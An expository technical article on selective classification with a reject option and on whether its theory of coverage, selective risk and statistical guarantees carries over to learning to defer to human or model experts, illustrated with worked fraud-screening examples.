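# Selective classification and why it does not carry over directly to deferral

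## Abstaining, deferring and the claim that one theory does not serve both

Selective classification is a branch of machine learning that studies classifiers that can decline to answer. An ordinary classifier assigns every input to a category, for example by labelling each scan healthy or diseased. A selective classifier declines to classify some inputs, normally those on which it is least confident, and makes fewer mistakes on the rest. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in papers of 1957 and 1970. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to deep neural networks.

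Learning to defer is a younger subject that superficially resembles selective classification. The classifier again declines to predict on some inputs, but it passes each of them to an expert, either a person or another model, whose answer counts as the system's own. Several papers on deferral argue that the decades of theory behind selective classification cannot be reused for this setting. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which part of the theory is meant.

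### Coverage and selective risk

Let x be an input and y its true label, with pairs (x, y) drawn at random from a fixed distribution. A classifier f takes x and returns a label f(x). A loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad that label is when the true label is y. The most common choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the expected loss is the error rate.

The input rarely settles the label. Two payments can agree in amount, shop and hour, and only one of them come from a stolen card. The posterior p(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input, and from it follows the classifier's expected loss on one particular input:

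r(x) = sum over all labels y of p(y|x) · ℓ(f(x), y)

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) call this the conditional expected risk in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. Under the 0-1 loss, it equals one minus the posterior probability of the label that f picked. If a payment has a 97 per cent chance of being honest and f labels it honest, r(x) is 0.03.

Real systems do not have the true posterior, so they use a confidence score κ(x) to sort inputs from sure to unsure. For a neural network, the final layer produces one positive number per label, and the numbers add up to one. The largest, called the softmax response, is the usual score. These numbers may not be accurate probabilities, but that is less of a problem for a selective classifier because it needs only the order of the inputs, as Geifman and El-Yaniv point out.

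The selective classifier itself is a pair (f, g). The selection function g(x) is 1 if the classifier answers x and 0 if it does not, and typically g(x) is 1 exactly when κ(x) reaches some threshold θ. Two numbers describe how well the pair does:

coverage: φ = E[ g(x) ]

selective risk: R = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x) ] / φ

Coverage, or the selection rate, is the fraction of inputs that the classifier accepts. Selective risk is the expected loss on those inputs alone. The factor g(x) removes rejected inputs from the average, and dividing by φ rescales what remains. Raising θ lowers coverage and, if the score is informative, also lowers selective risk. Neither quantity depends on what f would have predicted for rejected inputs. Franc and colleagues note that an optimal selective classifier can therefore make arbitrary predictions on rejected inputs.

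Abstention means that the system gives no answer, with either no penalty or a constant one. With a constant penalty ε, the expected loss is E[ ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x) + ε · (1 − g(x)) ], and Chow's rule minimizes it by abstaining wherever r(x) is above ε. Many applications have no natural ε. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that hands back control of a car. They prefer to fix a target for the selective risk and then maximize coverage.

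### When someone else answers

Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot whose network disengages and alerts the human driver to take over. This is an odd example for a theory of abstention, because a moving car cannot go without an answer. The outcome then depends on whether the driver brakes in time. Formally, though, the network's output is "don't know", and neither the coverage nor the selective risk includes the driver's mistakes.

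Suppose a bank's classifier screens 10,000 card payments a day. It decides 9,000 of them and gets 90 wrong, so coverage is 0.9 and selective risk is 1 per cent. The other 1,000 become fraud alerts. The bank could abstain by leaving the alerts unanswered. The payments would then lapse, the customers would use other cards, and the bank would lose about the same small amount of goodwill on each one.

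The bank could instead send the 1,000 alerts to analysts, who rule each payment honest or fraudulent and get some wrong. If the analysts err on 50, the bank makes 140 mistakes a day, or 1.4 per cent of all payments. If they err on 150, it makes 240, or 2.4 per cent. Selective risk is 1 per cent in both cases. Suppose the classifier would have got 120 of the alerts wrong if it had ruled on them itself. The bank would then have made 210 mistakes (2.1 per cent) without analysts, fewer than with the weaker analysts, but coverage and selective risk alone would not have shown this.

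Sending an alert to an analyst is deferral, and the number that moved is the system risk: the expected loss over all inputs, whoever answers them, plus any fees. For one expert e who charges a fee β per input,

system risk = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x) + (ℓ(e(x), y) + β) · (1 − g(x)) ]

which is the same as

φ · (selective risk) + (1 − φ) · (expert's expected loss on the deferred inputs + β)

Here 1 − φ is the deferral rate, the fraction of inputs that go to the expert. The expert appears only in the second product, and selective risk only in the first. If a review costs the bank one fiftieth as much as a mistake, the system risk with the weaker analysts is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × (0.15 + 0.02) = 0.026.

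Fees can change who ought to answer even when nobody's accuracy changes. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, routed multiple-choice questions in mathematics and history among three language models of the Qwen 2.5 family, with 7, 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters. When only errors counted, the largest model was the best choice for 82.2 per cent of the questions. With fees of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1 on top, the smallest was best for 56.8 per cent. (A fee of 1.0 is steep, since it equals the price of a wrong answer.)

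*Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) gives the general version, for any number of experts. A deferral function returns 0 if the system's own predictor should answer and j if expert j should. The system incurs the predictor's loss in the first case and a cost c_j(x, y) in the second, which is typically a base fee plus the expert's loss. This cost depends on the label y even when an expert is graded simply as right or wrong, because whether an analyst's ruling is a mistake depends on whether the payment really was fraudulent. The bank may add a further dependence on y if it considers a missed fraud worse than a blocked customer.

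Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, treats abstention as deferral with a single expert and a constant cost. Every abstention problem is therefore a simple deferral problem, and methods for deferral carry over directly to abstention. The dispute is over whether methods for abstention also carry over to deferral.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (2026) does not separate abstaining from deferring. It describes a selective classifier as abstaining and delegating ambiguous cases to human experts, and treats learning to defer as an expansion of the same framework. This is a fair description of how people use selective classifiers, but the paper's own cost structure has separate terms for the overhead of human review and the human error rate, and the error rate has no counterpart when the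 classifier abstains and nobody else answers.

### The claim and its four parts

The claim that selective classification does not work for deferral comes from the survey of earlier work in the 2024 regression paper. Mao and colleagues describe selective classification as optimising the error on non-abstained inputs under a fixed selection rate, and write that it "does not apply to the deferral case" in which the cost depends on the label and there are multiple experts. They give no proof or counterexample. They add that an earlier study reported that the approach performed worse than a rival in regression with one expert and a constant cost, but that result concerns plain abstention and is little evidence about deferral.

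Mao and colleagues argue against selective classification because of the costs and the experts. Both arise in classification as well as regression, so the regression setting does not explain their verdict. They have a separate objection for regression, aimed at methods that infer confidence from the size of the prediction, because a predicted price of 90 is no more certain than a predicted price of 3.

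Later papers on classification repeat the point in different words. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) says that selective methods use a fixed selection rate and cannot incorporate "expert-modeled cost functions", meaning costs that reflect how the experts perform. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) says that such methods "typically" fix the rate and cannot adapt to such costs. Cortes and colleagues return to the original two reasons, label-dependent costs and multiple experts, but now call the methods "not directly applicable".

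Mehryar Mohri and Yutao Zhong co-wrote all four papers, so these are not four independent judgements. The change in wording matters more than the repetition. If selective classification does not apply, its theory is of no use for deferral, but if it only does not apply directly, an adapted version might work well. The bank's figures make the weaker claim plausible. The stronger one needs an argument that is not in any of these passages.

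The 2024 paper is also slightly off in describing the selection rate as fixed, since that is only one way to set up the problem. Geifman and El-Yaniv, whom it cites for this description, fix the risk and let the rate vary. Franc and colleagues analyse both setups alongside Chow's version, which has an explicit cost, and remark that they knew of no earlier formal definition of the version with guaranteed coverage. The wording of DeSalvo and colleagues, which includes "typically", is more accurate.

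What remains is a bundle of four assertions, and they need not stand or fall together.

1. The objective is wrong. Selective classification looks at selective risk and coverage, while a deferring system has to answer for its system risk. The bank's example shows that the two can come apart. It leaves open how far apart they drift, and whether there are conditions under which a good selective classifier is also a good deferring one.

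2. The ranking score is wrong. A confidence score describes the classifier and nobody else. With an expert waiting, the natural comparison is between two expected losses (the difference rule: defer where the expert's, fee included, is the smaller). If the score is the only faulty component, one could swap it for a better one and keep the threshold, the coverage target and perhaps some of the guarantees.

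3. Label-dependent costs break the method. When the system decides whether to defer, y is unknown, so c(x, y) is unknown too. This sounds serious. Yet the classifier's own loss ℓ(f(x), y) depends on the same unknown label, and selective classification has coped with that since Chow. Something more specific than dependence on y would have to cause the trouble.

4. Several experts break the method. A selection function has two values, answer and do not answer. If a bank has a junior analyst, a specialist in stolen cards and a larger model, "do not answer" fails to name a recipient. DeSalvo and colleagues drop the yes-or-no step altogether: in their set-up the trained classifier is itself one of the experts, and a routing function picks one expert for each input. It is a further question whether that amounts to a new theory or to the old one with more options.

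### An example with four groups

A small invented example lets us check these claims by arithmetic. Inputs fall into four groups of equal size. The system knows each input's group but nothing else that helps predict who will get it right. We use the 0-1 loss, and the experts charge nothing unless a fee is stated. The classifier's column gives r(x) for every input in the group, and the experts' columns give the same quantity for the experts.

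| Group | Share of inputs | Classifier's error rate | Expert 1's error rate | Expert 2's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| B | 25% | 10% | 8% | 20% |
| C | 25% | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| D | 25% | 40% | 45% | 10% |

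## What is optimal when only accepted inputs count

Chow's original problem was reading printed characters. Worn type and noise make some characters ambiguous, so a machine that must name every one will get some wrong. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated this as a problem in statistical decision theory and stated the machine's task in two ways: minimise the expected loss, given a loss for each outcome, or minimise the error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, added a general relation between the error and rejection rates. Geifman and El-Yaniv prefer a third formulation, which sets a limit on selective risk.

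Let g(x) be the probability that the system accepts x, which can take any value from 0 to 1. Coverage φ and selective risk R are defined as before. Each of the three versions is a joint optimization over f and g.

- Constant cost: minimise E[ ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x) + ε · (1 − g(x)) ]
- Risk cap: maximise φ subject to R ≤ λ
- Coverage floor: minimise R subject to φ ≥ ω

The user supplies one number in each case: the penalty ε for a rejection, the highest tolerable selective risk λ, or the lowest tolerable coverage ω.

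The literature also calls the risk cap "bounded improvement" and the coverage floor "bounded abstention". Franc and colleagues presented the coverage floor as a new definition in their 2021 preprint, but in the 2023 journal version they credited both bounded versions to Tadeusz Pietraszek, who published them in 2005. In *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019) trace the coverage floor to Chow's 1957 paper, and the abstract of Chow's paper supports this.

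### One form of solution

What Franc and colleagues did establish is that the three problems have the same kind of answer. Their proof deals with the classifier first. Coverage depends only on g. Selective risk depends on f only through the conditional risk r(x):

R = E[ r(x) · g(x) ] / φ

Whatever g is, then, no classifier does better than one that makes r(x) as small as possible at every x. This is the Bayes classifier:

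f_B(x) = the label ŷ that minimises the sum over y of p(y|x) · ℓ(ŷ, y)

If a pair (f, g) meets a risk cap, replacing f with the Bayes classifier leaves coverage unchanged and cannot raise selective risk, so the new pair also meets the cap. The same replacement works for the other two versions of the problem, which leaves only g to find.

In practice, people have a trained network that they hope comes close to the Bayes classifier. Franc and colleagues therefore also solve for the best g when f is fixed and possibly poor. The steps below still hold in that case, with r(x) computed for f.

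With a constant cost, the quantity to minimise is

ε + E[ (r(x) − ε) · g(x) ]

Here the decision on one input does not affect any other. Accepting x helps if r(x) is below ε, hurts if r(x) is above ε, and makes no difference if they are equal, which gives Chow's rule.

Under a coverage floor, whether to accept an input depends on how its r(x) compares with that of other inputs. Suppose a selection function rejects some inputs with r(x) = 0.1 and accepts an equal mass of inputs with r(x) = 0.3. Swapping the two groups leaves coverage unchanged and lowers the loss. An optimal g allows no such swap, so it must accept inputs in order of increasing r(x) until coverage reaches ω. If this happens partway through a group of inputs with the same r(x), the system accepts only a fraction of that group.

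The risk cap looks harder because g appears in both the numerator and the denominator of R. Multiplying through by φ turns R ≤ λ into

E[ (r(x) − λ) · g(x) ] ≤ 0

Inputs with r(x) below λ now build up an allowance, and inputs with r(x) above λ draw on it. Every input contributes equally to coverage, so the best use of the allowance is to spend it on the cheapest inputs first, those only slightly riskier than λ, until it runs out. (If it never runs out, the system answers everything.)

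All three lines of reasoning end at the same function, with a threshold α and an acceptance probability ν:

g(x) = 1 if r(x) < α, ν if r(x) = α, 0 if r(x) > α

Only the recipe for the two constants differs.

| Version | Threshold α | Acceptance probability ν at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Constant cost ε | ε | any value |
| Risk cap λ | the r(x) at which the allowance runs out | allowance left ÷ allowance that all inputs at α would use |
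| Coverage floor ω | the r(x) at which the quota fills | (ω − mass below α) ÷ mass at α |

In the four groups introduced earlier, each with a quarter of the inputs, the classifier's error rates are 2, 10, 30 and 40 per cent for A to D. If the system must answer 60 per cent of inputs, it accepts all of groups A and B, which make up 50 per cent, and gets the other 10 per cent by accepting two fifths of group C. It accepts none of D. The loss on accepted inputs is 0.005 + 0.025 + 0.03 = 0.06, and dividing by 0.6 gives a selective risk of 10 per cent.

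If the risk cap is 10 per cent instead, group A builds up an allowance of 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02, and group B, which is exactly at the cap, uses none of it. Accepting all of group C would use 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, so the allowance again covers two fifths of the group and the rule is the same as before. With a constant cost of 0.30, the system accepts A and B and rejects D, and either choice is equally good for C. The same rule is therefore optimal there too, though not uniquely.

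One can therefore translate between the versions. *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* (Franc and Prusa, 2019) gives an explicit relation between the rejection cost and the target risk. A quota also always implies a rejection cost. An organisation that insists on answering 60 per cent of these inputs acts as though a rejection costs 0.30 of a mistake, even if nobody there has considered that figure. The translation depends on the distribution of inputs. If group A grew from 25 to 40 per cent of inputs and group C shrank from 25 to 10, A and B alone would cover the quota, and the implied rejection cost would fall to 0.10.

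### What the solution leaves undetermined

The Bayes classifier is an optimal choice of f, but not the only one, because predictions on rejected inputs can be arbitrary. For instance, the system rejects all of group D, so even if the classifier were wrong on every input in that group, coverage would still be 60 per cent and selective risk 10 per cent.

For plain abstention this freedom is harmless, since nobody sees those answers. But two selective classifiers with identical scores can still differ greatly. One may err on 40 per cent of group D and the other on all of it. A training procedure based only on selective risk and coverage would not favour the better one.

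The solution also needs only the order in which r(x) ranks the inputs, not its true value. Franc and colleagues define a proper uncertainty score as any function s(x) for which r(x) < r(x′) always implies s(x) < s(x′). Replacing r with s and adjusting the threshold to match leaves the accepted inputs unchanged. A confidence score works equally well if it ranks the inputs in the opposite order. How closely commonly used scores follow this order is an empirical question.

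Suppose a network halves every risk, so that the four groups appear to have error rates of 0.01, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.20. Under a coverage floor, this does no harm because the groups stay in the same order. Chow's rule, applied literally, can go wrong. With a rejection cost of 0.18, it should reject group C, whose true risk is 0.30, but it accepts C because the network estimates that risk as 0.15. Lowering the threshold to 0.09 fixes this, but requires knowing that the network's estimates are off by half.

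With a coverage floor, the threshold can also be set using unlabelled inputs, since coverage does not depend on y. Shekhar and colleagues estimate the posterior from labelled examples and then use unlabelled ones to decide where to start abstaining. A risk cap requires labels, because checking it means counting mistakes.

Estimation errors that change how inputs rank by risk are worse. Fumera and colleagues (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated posteriors are wrong. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and reported better results with it on remote-sensing images. Suppose a bank's network estimates its risk accurately when it labels a payment honest, but reports a risk of 5 per cent when it labels a payment fraudulent and the true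 risk is 15 per cent. A single threshold at 10 per cent then accepts these fraud verdicts but rejects honest verdicts with a 12 per cent risk. A separate threshold for each label can correct this. The optimality result still holds, because it concerns the true r(x), but it does not extend to an estimate unless the estimate at least ranks the inputs correctly.

### Why the threshold sometimes needs a coin

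Accepting only part of a group, as with two fifths of group C, can make a large difference. In a second invented example, four types of input have masses 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with error rates of 0, 10, 12 and 13 per cent, and the required coverage is at least 0.5.

| Rule | Inputs accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic threshold | all with error rates of 0 and 10 per cent | 0.7 | 4.3% |
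| Best deterministic subset | all with error rates of 0 and 13 per cent | 0.5 | 2.6% |
| Randomised threshold | all with error rate 0, a third of those with 10 per cent | 0.5 | 2.0% |

The error-free inputs cover only 0.4, so the system needs another 0.1 to reach the quota of 0.5. A deterministic threshold has to accept all inputs of the next type, which has mass 0.3, and so exceeds the quota. The randomised threshold accepts each of those inputs with probability (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.3 = 1/3 and meets the quota exactly. Its loss is 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01, so the average loss on accepted inputs is 0.01 / 0.5, or 2 per cent.

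In the middle row, the system must treat all inputs of a type alike but may accept any combination of types. Its best choice is to accept the riskiest type and reject the two safer ones, because the riskiest has the right size. So without randomisation the optimal rule need not be a threshold on r(x), and ranking the inputs correctly is no longer enough to find it. Finding the best combination becomes a packing problem, and problems of this sort make deterministic deferral under a budget computationally hard.

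A risk cap raises the same difficulty. With a cap of 5 per cent, no deterministic rule in this example covers more than 0.7 of the inputs, but a randomised rule can cover 0.77. Accepting the error-free type leaves an allowance of 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. The 10 per cent type uses 0.015 of it, and the remaining 0.005 is enough to accept a little over a third of the 12 per cent type. The threshold is then at 12 per cent, above the 5 per cent cap, because the cap limits the average error over all accepted inputs.

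The coin flip is needed only when a noticeable share of inputs score exactly at the threshold. For two labels, Shekhar and colleagues prove the result for any distribution and show that a deterministic rule is enough when there is no such share. Chow's 1957 treatment implicitly assumed this case. The difference rarely matters for a network that gives nearly every image its own score. It can matter for a decision tree, which gives every input in a leaf the same score, or for a system that rounds its confidence to the nearest ten per cent, because both produce large ties.

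The system does not have to choose at random among tied inputs. The optimality conditions of Franc and colleagues fix how much of the tied mass it accepts, but not which part. A bank could accept tied payments whose serial numbers end in certain digits, provided that the digits are unrelated to fraud. The same payment would then get the same answer on every run, though a customer might find this no easier to accept than a random choice.

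### Mistakes that cost different amounts

The derivation above still holds when some mistakes are worse than others. Chow's 1970 analysis used the 0-1 loss, but the loss ℓ enters the derivation only through r(x), which is an expected loss and need not be an error rate.

Suppose a missed fraud costs the bank 10 and a blocked honest payment costs 1. One payment has a 5 per cent chance of being fraudulent. The expected loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for passing it and 0.95 for blocking it, so the Bayes classifier passes it and r(x) is 0.5. A second payment has a 60 per cent chance of being fraudulent, so the classifier blocks it, with an expected loss of 0.4. If the bank has to abstain on one of the two, it should abstain on the first because its expected loss is higher, even though its label is more certain (95 per cent against 60).

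Under the 0-1 loss the order is reversed, with risks of 0.05 and 0.40. A bank that kept ranking payments by their highest predicted probability would therefore reject the wrong one, because that score does not match its loss. Computing r(x) with the bank's actual loss corrects the ranking. The threshold and the three versions of the problem do not change.

Guan (2019), in *MOBA*, writes out the two-class problem with a coverage floor and unequal costs. The objective is the total cost of false negatives and false positives, each type with its own cost, divided by the number of accepted inputs, with a limit on the share rejected. This is selective risk with a weighted loss. Guan objects that the costs are hard to obtain, usually differ between classes, and can change after training. The paper also describes an older cost model, due to Francesco Tortorella, in which even the cost of a rejection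 differs between the two classes, so label-dependent costs did not originate in the deferral literature.

Some objectives, such as class-balanced error, cannot be optimized with r(x). Class-balanced error averages the error rates of the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The weight of a mistake depends on how many inputs of that class the system has accepted, so a decision about one input changes the value of decisions about others. *Learning to reject meets longtail learning* (2024) derives an optimal rule for this case, with a fundamentally different form from Chow's.

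Another case arises when some inputs come from a source that the classifier was never meant to handle, such as a photograph of a cat sent to a classifier of scans. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, ask which inputs a system should then accept. Their answer is again a threshold, but on the score

r(x) + μ · p_O(x) / p_I(x)

where p_O and p_I are the densities of foreign and genuine inputs at x, and the constant μ sets how much weight the suspicion of foreignness gets. In a synthetic test they required the system to accept at least 70 per cent of genuine inputs and at most 20 per cent of foreign ones. A method that combined both scores reached a selective risk of 13.3 per cent. Two methods that relied on a single fixed score reached 14.3 and 15.7, and one could not meet the limits at all. The structure of the solution survived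 a change in the problem here, and only the ranking score had to change. That is some encouragement for anyone hoping to adapt the theory to deferral, although a foreign input is still one that nobody answers.

### Why not simply name a cost

The constant-cost version is the easiest of the three to solve, and its threshold is ε. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, give two reasons not to rely on it, even if all three versions share a solution.

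Their practical reason is that in many applications the cost of a rejection is hard or impossible to quantify. Franc and colleagues add that it may be in different units from the loss, as when a misdiagnosis harms a patient but a rejection takes up a doctor's time. People often know what error rate they can tolerate, but using that figure as the rejection cost gives a much stricter rule than using it as a cap on risk. In the example with four types of input, a risk cap of 5 per cent allows a coverage of 0.77, while a rejection cost of 0.05 allows only 0.4. This is because Chow's rule then requires every accepted input to have a risk of 5 per cent or less, whereas the cap applies only to the average risk of accepted inputs.

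El-Yaniv and Wiener's other reason is more theoretical. The expected loss with a constant cost depends on just two properties of the selective classifier:

ε · (1 − φ) + R · φ

A theorem that bounds this sum for one value of ε is of little use to someone with a different ε or with a cap to meet. Separate bounds on R and φ are useful to everyone, because anyone can insert them into the criterion their application requires. On this view, the question of which version is right is ill-defined until an application is specified.

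To show where the bounded versions suit better, they take an example from Pietraszek in which a human expert with limited capacity handles the rejected inputs. A coverage floor protects that expert from overload but doesn't account for the expert's errors. The claim to serve any criterion likewise covers only criteria that can be computed from R and φ, which excludes the bank's system risk. If every rejected input had the same expected cost, ε could represent the cost of using the analysts, and Chow's rule would be optimal for deferral as well. When that cost varies between inputs, the total depends on which inputs the system rejects as well as how many.

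## What the guarantees on accepted inputs promise

The optimal rules depend on the true distribution of inputs and labels, which nobody knows. A designer has only a finite set of labelled examples, which can at most support a bound that keeps the selective risk below some figure, either with certainty or with a stated probability. A bank or hospital moving from abstention to deferral would probably want to keep these bounds more than any other part of the theory.

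### Zero error when labels carry no noise

El-Yaniv and Wiener began with an idealised case in which the same input always has the same label and the true labelling rule belongs to a known set of candidate rules, called a hypothesis class. The training sample rules out every candidate that mislabels any of its examples, and the true rule always remains. Their strategy accepts an input only if all remaining candidates give it the same label.

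Suppose every payment above some unknown amount is fraudulent and every payment below it is honest. In the training sample, the largest honest payment is €400 and the smallest fraudulent one is €520, so the cut-off could be anywhere in between. Every cut-off in that range makes a payment of €300 honest and one of €600 fraudulent, so the system accepts both, meaning that it classifies them. A payment of €450 could be either, depending on the cut-off, so the system rejects it and leaves it unclassified. The system cannot misclassify an accepted payment, because the true cut-off is in the range and every cut-off in the range gives that payment the same label.

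No strategy that guarantees zero error can accept more inputs than this one. If another strategy accepted the €450 payment and classified it as honest, it could be wrong, because the true cut-off might be €420.

The price is coverage. With N candidate rules and m training examples, coverage is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than

1 − ( N · ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / m

For 100 candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the system rejects at most 0.7 per cent of inputs. For 20,000 candidates, the formula's lower bound on the share of inputs accepted is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The usual bound on the error of a classifier that answers everything grows much more slowly, because it depends only on the logarithm of the number of candidates. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that for some classes, any strategy with guaranteed zero error must reject as much as the formula allows, up to a constant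 factor, so a better proof would not remove the problem.

Coverage can be even lower when the class is infinite. If the candidates are all the straight lines in a plane and the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, the strategy may reject every input, however large the sample. When the inputs come from a less contrived distribution, a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, coverage approaches 1 as the sample grows.

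### What remains when labels are noisy

When the input does not determine the label, no rule can guarantee zero error. For this noisy setting, El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, therefore aim for a system that, with high probability, does at least as well on accepted inputs as the best rule in the class. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, set a stricter goal, requiring the system to give the same label as the best rule on every input it accepts.

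The strategy still accepts an input only if all the remaining candidates agree on it, but one mistake no longer eliminates a candidate. It keeps every candidate whose training error is within some margin of the lowest, and the margin is wide enough that the best rule is very probably among them.

This guarantee is much weaker than zero error. If the best straight line gets 20 per cent of the accepted payments wrong, so does the selective classifier. The margin is also very wide. For straight lines in a plane, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 33 percentage points, so the strategy cannot discard a line with a training error of 40 per cent even if the best line's is 10 per cent. With a million examples, the margin is still about 4 points. Coverage approaches 1 as the number of examples grows, but only under further conditions on the noise and on how quickly near-best rules come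 to agree.

Even finding the rule with the lowest training error is computationally hard, so El-Yaniv and Wiener tested an approximation, which the guarantee does not cover. It measures how much the training error rises when the model has to give an input the opposite label, and rejects inputs for which the rise is small. This did better than the usual practice of rejecting inputs near the decision boundary on five of six medical data sets, and matched it on the sixth.

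### Certifying a threshold for a trained network

Geifman and El-Yaniv take a trained network and its confidence score as given and certify only the threshold. The user of their algorithm chooses a target risk r\* and a failure probability δ, and supplies a calibration sample of m labelled examples not used in training.

1. Sort the calibration examples by confidence.
2. Take the score of the middle example as the threshold, and count the accepted examples, n, and the mistakes among them, k.
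3. Compute an upper bound b on the true selective risk at that threshold.
4. If b is below r\*, try a lower threshold, which accepts more. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. Halve the remaining range each time, and stop after log₂ m tests, rounded up.

The bound b in step 3 is the solution of

sum over j from 0 to k of C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ / (number of tests)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The left side is the probability of k or fewer mistakes in n answers if the true error rate were b. A higher error rate would make the observed result even less likely. Each test has its own chance of misleading the user, so the algorithm divides δ among them.

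Suppose the bank fixed its threshold in advance and the classifier made no mistakes on 300 accepted calibration payments. The left side is then (1 − b)^300, and setting it equal to 0.05 gives b = 0.0099. The bank can be 95 per cent confident that its selective risk is below about 1 per cent. A single mistake would raise the bound to 1.6 per cent. If the bank had instead chosen the threshold through a search with nine tests on a sample of 400 payments, 300 of which were accepted, 0.05/9 would replace 0.05, and the bound with no mistakes would be 1.7 per cent. To certify a risk below 0.1 per cent at a fixed threshold, the bank would need about 3,000 accepted payments without a mistake.

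Nothing in this argument requires a good network or a good score. A poor score costs coverage, but the bound still holds.

The best-known result from 2017 is for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Geifman and El-Yaniv reported a guaranteed top-5 error of 2 per cent, with probability 99.9 per cent, at almost 60 per cent coverage. (A top-5 error means that the true category is not among the network's five best guesses.) The error on separate test images was 1.89 per cent. When only the network's first guess counted, it answered 26 per cent of the images under the same 2 per cent target.

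However, the published counts do not support the 99.9 per cent. The calibration sample had about 25,000 images. The network accepted 59.4 per cent of them and got 1.81 per cent of those wrong, which is roughly 269 mistakes in 14,850 answers. If the true error rate were exactly 2 per cent, a count that low would occur about one time in twenty. Solving the equation for these counts gives a bound of about 2.3 per cent instead of 2 per cent.

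The proof also has a gap. It treats each threshold as fixed beforehand, but the algorithm takes its thresholds from the calibration scores and uses the result of each test to choose the next one. A cautious user could correct for this by dividing δ by the number of possible thresholds, here 25,000, which would raise the bound only to about 2.5 per cent.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee applies to the one threshold the user ends up with. Some newer guarantees hold only on average over the calibration samples the user might have drawn. Suppose nine banks in ten end up with a selective risk of 0.5 per cent and the tenth with 5 per cent. The average is 0.95 per cent, which satisfies a limit of 1 per cent on average. A guarantee that each bank stays below 1 per cent with 95 per cent probability would rule this out.

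Conformal methods give guarantees that hold on average. They use calibration examples to limit the error on the next input, and they mainly assume exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new input were equally likely to arrive in any order. Conformal risk control, one such method, originally required a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter, but selective risk can rise. If a system makes one mistake in ten accepted answers and a stricter threshold removes one correct answer, its error rate goes from 1/10 to 1/9.

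Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, drops that requirement. His method keeps a total, much like the allowance under a risk cap. With a target risk of α, each accepted mistake adds 1 − α to the total, each accepted correct answer subtracts α, and each rejected input leaves it unchanged. The method picks the lowest threshold at which the total over the calibration examples is at most zero.

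How well this carries over to the next input depends on the stability of the threshold. Let K be the largest number of places that the threshold moves in the confidence ranking when one example drops out. With n calibration examples,

P(wrong and accepted) ≤ α · P(accepted) + 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1)

For α = 0.1, n = 1,000 and an average K of 5, the last term is 0.009. Dividing the inequality by coverage gives a bound on selective risk, so at a coverage of one half the excess is 1.8 percentage points. Angelopoulos's statement of the result omits this division. Unlike the 2017 bound, this one gets looser when the score is poor. If the error rate stays close to α over a long stretch of the ranking, removing one example can move the threshold far.

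Angelopoulos tried the method on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90 per cent. The correction for instability, estimated by resampling the calibration data, was 0.006. Adding it raised accuracy from just below the target to just above it. Learn then Test, an older method with a high-probability guarantee, was much more conservative, and its results varied more between samples. Angelopoulos does not prove that the resampling estimate is reliable and leaves that to future work.

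Xu, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, first posted in 2025, address a different obstacle, which is that selection breaks exchangeability. Their system first decides whether to accept an input and then returns a set of plausible labels, large enough to keep the expected loss below α. The loss might be 1 when the set misses the true label. If the calibration examples alone determine the acceptance threshold, the new input has no influence on it and is therefore no longer interchangeable with them.

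One version of the method, SCRC-T, restores the balance by including the new input when it sets the acceptance threshold. It can do this because the threshold depends on confidence and not on labels, but it has to repeat the calculation for every input. The other version, SCRC-I, computes its thresholds once and adds a safety margin. On retinal photographs with five grades of diabetic eye disease, SCRC-I kept the loss at about 0.093, below the limit of 0.1, but its sets contained 2.57 grades on average. A doctor may find a set covering half the scale useful as a warning, but a bank that has to pass or block a payment can do little with the set "honest or fraudulent".

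### A separate limit for each kind of mistake

In the earlier example, the bank's classifier labels 9,000 payments and gets 90 wrong. Suppose 100 of those 9,000 payments are fraudulent, and all 90 mistakes are frauds it labelled legitimate. Its selective risk is 1 per cent, yet it misses 90 per cent of the frauds among the payments it labels.

Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, limit the two kinds of mistake separately. Their selective type I error is the error rate on accepted inputs that truly belong to class 1, and the selective type II error is the same rate for class 2. The system assigns inputs that score above an upper threshold to one class and inputs that score below a lower threshold to the other, and leaves those in between undecided.

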